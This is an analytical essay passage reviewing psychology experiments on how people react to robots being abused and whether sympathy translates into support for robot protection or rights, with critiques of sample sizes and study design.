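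A better test would start with one piece of footage and vary only the apparent motive of the man with the hockey stick and the visible damage to the robot. Researchers could tell some viewers that he is an engineer checking the robot's balance, and others that he is a former employee taking revenge on the machine that replaced him. They could also digitally add a torn-off panel and trailing wires to half the videos. The robot would do the same things in every version, so any difference between the groups would come from the man's apparent motive or the visible damage.

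## From sympathy to protection and rights

Someone who feels sorry for a mistreated robot may conclude that the act was wrong, that this particular robot should be protected, or that machines in general should have rights. Suppose three neighbours see a teenager kick over a delivery robot. Ella thinks the kick was nasty, and would think the same if he had kicked over a child's snowman. Finn wants the company to send someone out with the robot, because it brings his mother's prescriptions and he has grown fond of it. Grace wants a law against cruelty to robots, for the robots' own sake. All three may have felt sorry for the robot, but only Grace supports robot rights.

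### The same beating for a man and a robot

In June 2019, the special-effects company Corridor Digital released a staged video in which engineers torment what looks like the humanoid robot Atlas until it turns on them. The company had filmed a man in a tracksuit playing the victim and then replaced him with a computer-generated Atlas. The same abuse therefore existed in two versions, one with a human victim and one with a robot, so researchers could compare people's reactions to each without hurting anyone.

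Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, cut each version into 16 clips. In 14 clips, people abuse the victim in ways ranging from insults to kicks and gunshots. In the other two, the victim fights back. The researchers recruited 166 people online and showed each person only one version. Participants rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"), where 2 meant "unacceptable" and 3 "frowned upon".

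Participants rated the abuse 2.40 on average when the victim was a man and 2.53 when it was a robot. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.275), and the researchers conclude that participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human.

The sample was too small to establish that. After exclusions, 59 people had seen the man and 68 the robot, which gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, but only a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.2. The result is still evidence against a large difference. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37 points, so people probably found abuse of the robot no more than about a third of a point more acceptable than abuse of the man.

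Each participant saw only one version, which may explain why the gap was so small. People who saw the robot may have compared a gunshot with the milder things people do to robots, while people who saw the man may have compared it with other violence between humans. Similarly, people who rate one animal each might call a mouse large and an elephant small without thinking the mouse is bigger. The gap might have been much wider if each participant had rated both versions.

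Another problem is that the researchers excluded 39 people who had seen the video before or found the clips unrealistic. Of the 34 who found them unrealistic, 23 had watched the real man and 11 the animated robot, perhaps because the actor moved stiffly to imitate a machine. Excluding people because of how they reacted to the clips can undo the balance that random assignment creates. With everyone included, the gap grew to 0.20 points (p = 0.076).

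These clips are closer to robot fiction than most abuse footage, because actors performed them as part of a story. But participants saw the 14 abuse clips in random order, which removed the gradual escalation that a film-maker would use to build sympathy. The experiment also had no group that watched the robot working without being abused, so it can't show whether watching abuse changes people's views about robots.

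### When the robot fights back

Participants did judge the robot more harshly than the man in the two clips of the victim fighting back. They gave the man 3.74, close to "discretionary", and the robot 2.99, or "frowned upon" (p = 0.003). They had just watched 14 scenes of provocation, and the man and the robot made the same movements.

Participants also rated the robot's response 1.08 points more abusive than the man's. Each point of abusiveness went with 0.51 points less acceptability, so the difference in perceived abusiveness accounts for 0.55 of the roughly 0.74-point gap in acceptability. Bartneck and Keijsers treat perceived abusiveness as the explanation for the gap. But calling an act abusive is already a way of condemning it, so the analysis mostly shows that people who disapproved on one scale also disapproved on the other.

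The researchers speculate that people may grant robots the same protection from harm as humans but not the same right to defend themselves. They also mention that the media often show robots rising up against their masters, which could make a robot that fights back seem threatening. If so, older science fiction may make people less sympathetic to a rebellious robot in a new film. A simpler explanation may be that a blow from a heavy metal robot looks more dangerous than the same blow from a man.

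The result matters for fiction because many stories follow this plot. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots work as slaves and then revolt, and an audience that condemned their treatment might still turn against them in the last act.

### What cruelty says about the person

People could condemn the abuse of a robot because they see the robot as a victim, or because they object to brutality whatever its target. Bartneck and Keijsers think it more likely that participants saw the robot as human-like. They argue that people who objected only to violence would have judged the man and the robot alike for fighting back. But in the clips of fighting back, the people under attack were human whether the attacker was the man or the robot, so the clips are weak evidence about why participants disapproved of attacks on a robot.

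A moral objection to cruelty doesn't require a victim with feelings. Immanuel Kant held that people owe nothing directly to animals, but that someone who is cruel to a dog becomes harder towards other people. The same argument works for robots, and some participants in the video experiment described in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* made it themselves. One expected that a person who wanted to treat a robot badly would want to treat people badly too. Another asked, in an answer printed in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"

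In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) asked 146 US adults to read about people's behaviour towards robots and rate each person's prudence, justice, courage and temperance from 1 to 10. The stories covered ten levels of moral permissibility, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one level. The people in the least permissible stories averaged about 3.1 for virtue, and those in the most permissible averaged about 7.9.

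The experiment tested an idea from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that cruelty to a robot is a real vice but doubts that kindness to one is a real virtue. If most people agreed, they would condemn cruelty more than they praised kindness. The average ratings for the worst and best stories were both about 2.4 points from the middle of the scale, which doesn't suggest this asymmetry. But that comparison is fair only if the best acts were as good as the worst were bad, which is hard to establish. The main analysis compared virtue ratings with participants' own ratings of permissibility and also didn't confirm the asymmetry, but the permissibility ratings had a reliability of only 0.29.

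The experiment is better evidence that people judge someone's character by how they treat a robot. Adding a version in which the same person smashed a printer would make it more informative. If readers thought equally badly of that person, they would be judging the destructiveness, which has little to do with robots.

A hateful villain can therefore make an audience condemn the abuse of a robot without making anyone think the robot matters for its own sake. Ella could watch such a film, despise the villain and still see no reason to give robots rights.

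### Believing in a mind and behaving accordingly

One would expect people to be more reluctant to mistreat a robot if they think it has a mind. One research team tested this in two experiments by telling some people that a robot could think and feel and others that it couldn't, even if it seemed to.

In the first experiment, 193 people read about someone insulting a robot, playing with its power supply, refusing to share a reward with it or switching it off against its wishes. Those who had read that the robot could think and feel condemned the treatment more, averaging 3.27 out of 7 compared with 2.96 (p = 0.034). The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, and both averages are below the midpoint of 4. People may not object much to mild mistreatment, even when they have just read that the robot has feelings.

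In the second, 67 people spent ten minutes with Vector, a toy robot that fits in one hand. Instructions on a tablet had them try commands and actions, including calling Vector a bad robot and shaking it upside down. Participants who had read that Vector could think and feel later condemned repeated treatment of this kind more strongly than the others did (3.98 against 3.57 out of 5, a difference of about half a standard deviation).

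Before answering those questions, participants chose a review to be displayed publicly next to Vector. All the reviews were positive, but some were more condescending, and the researchers counted choosing one of those as humiliating the robot. The description of Vector's mind did not significantly affect their choices (p = 0.262). Participants who condemned mistreatment more were more likely to pick a condescending review, with about three times the odds for each extra point of condemnation.

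That apparent hypocrisy may have more to do with the measure. People often talk down to things they are fond of, such as puppies, so a patronising review could show affection. The experiment could also have missed a substantial effect. With about 33 people in each group, it needed a gap as large as 50% versus 82% to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The description probably changed beliefs less than one might assume. In a pilot study, people who read that Vector could think and feel rated its mental capacities at only 2.64 out of 5, compared with 1.90 for those who read that it couldn't. So the experiment doesn't show that people convinced a robot can suffer would mistreat it anyway.

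### Helping a robot in the room

*Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on what people do when someone mistreats a robot in front of them. Each of 48 participants learned Braille letters alongside an actor posing as another participant, while a small toy robot called Cozmo faced them across the table. Whenever the actor got an answer wrong, he mistreated Cozmo. He began with insults such as "stupid toy", then shook the robot, and finally knocked it over.

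Of the 48 participants, 45 set Cozmo upright, 38 of them in front of the actor, and 27 said something to discourage the actor. But nobody explicitly told him to stop. The closest anyone came was a remark such as "You probably shouldn't do that."

Setting the robot upright is weak evidence of moral concern, because most people would also pick up a lamp that someone had knocked over. The researchers asked participants why they had intervened or set the robot upright, and sorted each answer into one or more categories.

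| Reason for helping | Responses |
|---|---|
| Felt bad for the robot | 18 |
| Wanted it to work and perform | 14 |
| The treatment didn't seem right | 11 |
| For the good of the experiment | 10 |
| To avoid breaking it | 9 |
| Wanted things orderly | 6 |
| The robot was annoying | 5 |
| Other | 11 |

Feeling bad for Cozmo was the most common single reason, but practical reasons were more common overall. One participant said, "I don't have robot repair money." Some of those who said they hadn't intervened thought it wasn't their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object.

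Tan and colleagues also varied Cozmo's reaction to the abuse. In some sessions it ignored the actor, in others it acted sad and later angry, and in the rest it looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds. Participants reported more distress when it shut down than when it acted sad and later angry (5.71 versus 4.46 out of 7), but there was no good evidence that its reaction affected how many helped. The researchers suggest that an angry robot may look able to defend itself. With only 16 people seeing each reaction, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on helping.

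### Shaking a robot that cries

Picking up a toy robot takes almost no effort, but in one of Marieke Wieringa's robot-shaking experiments, being kind to the robot meant spending longer on a boring task. Participants could shorten the task by shaking the robot for longer, according to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but when the robot made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task instead.

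This is some of the best evidence that sympathy can change behaviour, since people gave up their own time. But neither the university nor Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* gives the number of participants or the size of the effect. People may also have wanted to avoid an unpleasant noise. Testing a robot that sounded like a car alarm when shaken would help separate pity from irritation.

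Wieringa concludes from the experiments that governments should regulate when robots and chatbots may express emotions, not that robots need rights. Wieringa worries that companies will exploit people's compassion, for example by selling a virtual pet that owners must pay to feed. Someone persuaded by this argument could respond to a film about a crying robot by supporting limits on robots' displays of emotion.

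A story can also affect behaviour. Wieringa and colleagues cite an experiment in which people hesitated longer before striking a bug-like robot with a hammer if they had read a short background story about its preferences and experiences. This is close to the claim about fiction, but people who hesitate may still strike, and the story was about the same robot they had to hit.

Instructions or curiosity can also override sympathy. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) describe a repeat of one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot in place of the person receiving electric shocks. Every participant gave the maximum shock of 450 volts, compared with about two-thirds in Milgram's best-known version with a human victim. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, one participant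 who had expected to hit a robot recalled looking forward to it: "I wanted to be the first to properly break it."

### From one robot to all of them

The experiment described in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* comes closer to the question of rights, because participants wrote about whether society should have laws to protect robots. The average age, the numbers of men and women, and the average anger match exactly in the two papers, so they appear to report on the same 201 people and should count as one experiment.

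Each participant watched one of three videos. Those who saw people kick and shove a two-legged robot or a humanoid reported more anger (4.19 and 4.12) than those who saw someone tear the legs off a spider-like robot (3.04), a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The choice of video explained about 8% of the variation in anger but only 3% of the variation in guilt. Guilt averaged 3.46 for the two-legged robot, 3.15 for the humanoid and 2.70 for the spider. The 2025 paper says guilt was significantly higher for both of the more human-like robots than for the spider, but its figures show a significant difference only for the two-legged one.

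The kind of abuse differed between the videos, so the robot's shape may not explain the difference in reactions. Some people who watched the spider lose its legs assumed this was a test of how well it could cope without them, which would make the act seem less cruel. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the effect of shape. It analyses 1,395 stories that 465 people wrote about humans treating robots well or badly. Signs that the writers saw robots as moral patients were about as common for machine-like robots as for human-like or animal-like ones.

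In their written answers, people who had seen the spider mostly rejected special laws. One replied, "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'." Those who had seen the two-legged robot or the humanoid were more divided. The 2026 paper separates participants who put most weight on care and fairness from those who gave relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In the second, more traditional group, about 40% of the 68 people who saw either of these two robots supported some legal protection. In the other group, many would support it only if robots became sentient or joined families at home.

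The 2026 paper concludes that human likeness decides whether robots get moral consideration, which goes well beyond what it measured. The scales covered anger and willingness to interact with robots, and values made a significant difference only to willingness to be physically near the robot (5.97 against 5.46). Support for laws appears only in the written answers, and some people who wanted laws were worried about human behaviour rather than robots.

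The table shows how far each measure goes from sympathy towards protection and rights. It includes the YouTube experiment by Küster and colleagues, in which people rated how much compassion, fairness and protection a robot deserved.

| Study | What people judged or did | Groups compared | What the answer concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and Keijsers | Acceptability of each act | Human or robot victim | The act |
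| Wang and colleagues | Virtue of the person acting | Better or worse treatment of robots | The person |
| Experiments describing a robot's mind | Condemnation of mistreatment; choice of review | Robot with or without a mind | The act and this robot |
| Tan and colleagues | Helping the robot | Different reactions from the robot | This robot |
| Radboud University | Doing a boring task or shaking the robot | Silent or crying robot | This robot |
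| Küster et al. | Moral patiency of the robot | Harmed or unharmed robot | This robot |
| *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* | Anger and guilt; written views on laws | Three mistreated robots | Feelings, and robots in general |

Of these comparisons, only the one between harmed and unharmed robots can show how watching abuse affects moral judgement, and those judgements were about the robots in the videos. None tests whether watching abuse increases support for rights for machines in general. The published designs also lack a follow-up, so they can't show whether a change in judgement or behaviour would last until the next day.

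### Whether a ban on cruelty is a right

A defender of the claim about fiction could reply that protection from cruelty is itself a right. It was the only one of 11 possible rights that Lima and colleagues' participants favoured at the start. If sympathetic stories strengthen support for that protection, they make people more willing to grant robots at least one right, even if people oppose others, such as voting.

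An experiment with children shows that people can object to harming a robot without thinking it should have rights. As Bartneck and Keijsers describe it, Kahn and colleagues let children get to know a humanoid robot called Robovie before someone locked it in a closet despite its protests. Just over half of the 15-year-olds objected to locking Robovie in the closet or crushing it once nobody needed it. But the vast majority didn't think it should be paid or allowed to vote, and fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. Many people similarly think it is acceptable to own and even kill animals, but not to torment them.

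The reply is a good answer to anyone who counts only votes and wages as rights. But banning an act doesn't always give a right to the thing it protects. Many countries forbid people to damage historic buildings, and nobody thinks the buildings have rights. Ella could vote for a ban on cruelty to robots to discourage bullies, and Grace could vote for it because she thinks robots can be wronged. In a survey that covered only the ban, they would appear to agree.

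Researchers could separate these views by removing the human abuser from the story. Suppose an automatic press in an empty factory slowly crushes a robot that begs it to stop. Nobody is being cruel or watching, so Ella has no reason to object, but Grace does. If a sympathetic film made people more likely to want the press switched off, the film would have given them a reason to protect the robot for its own sake.
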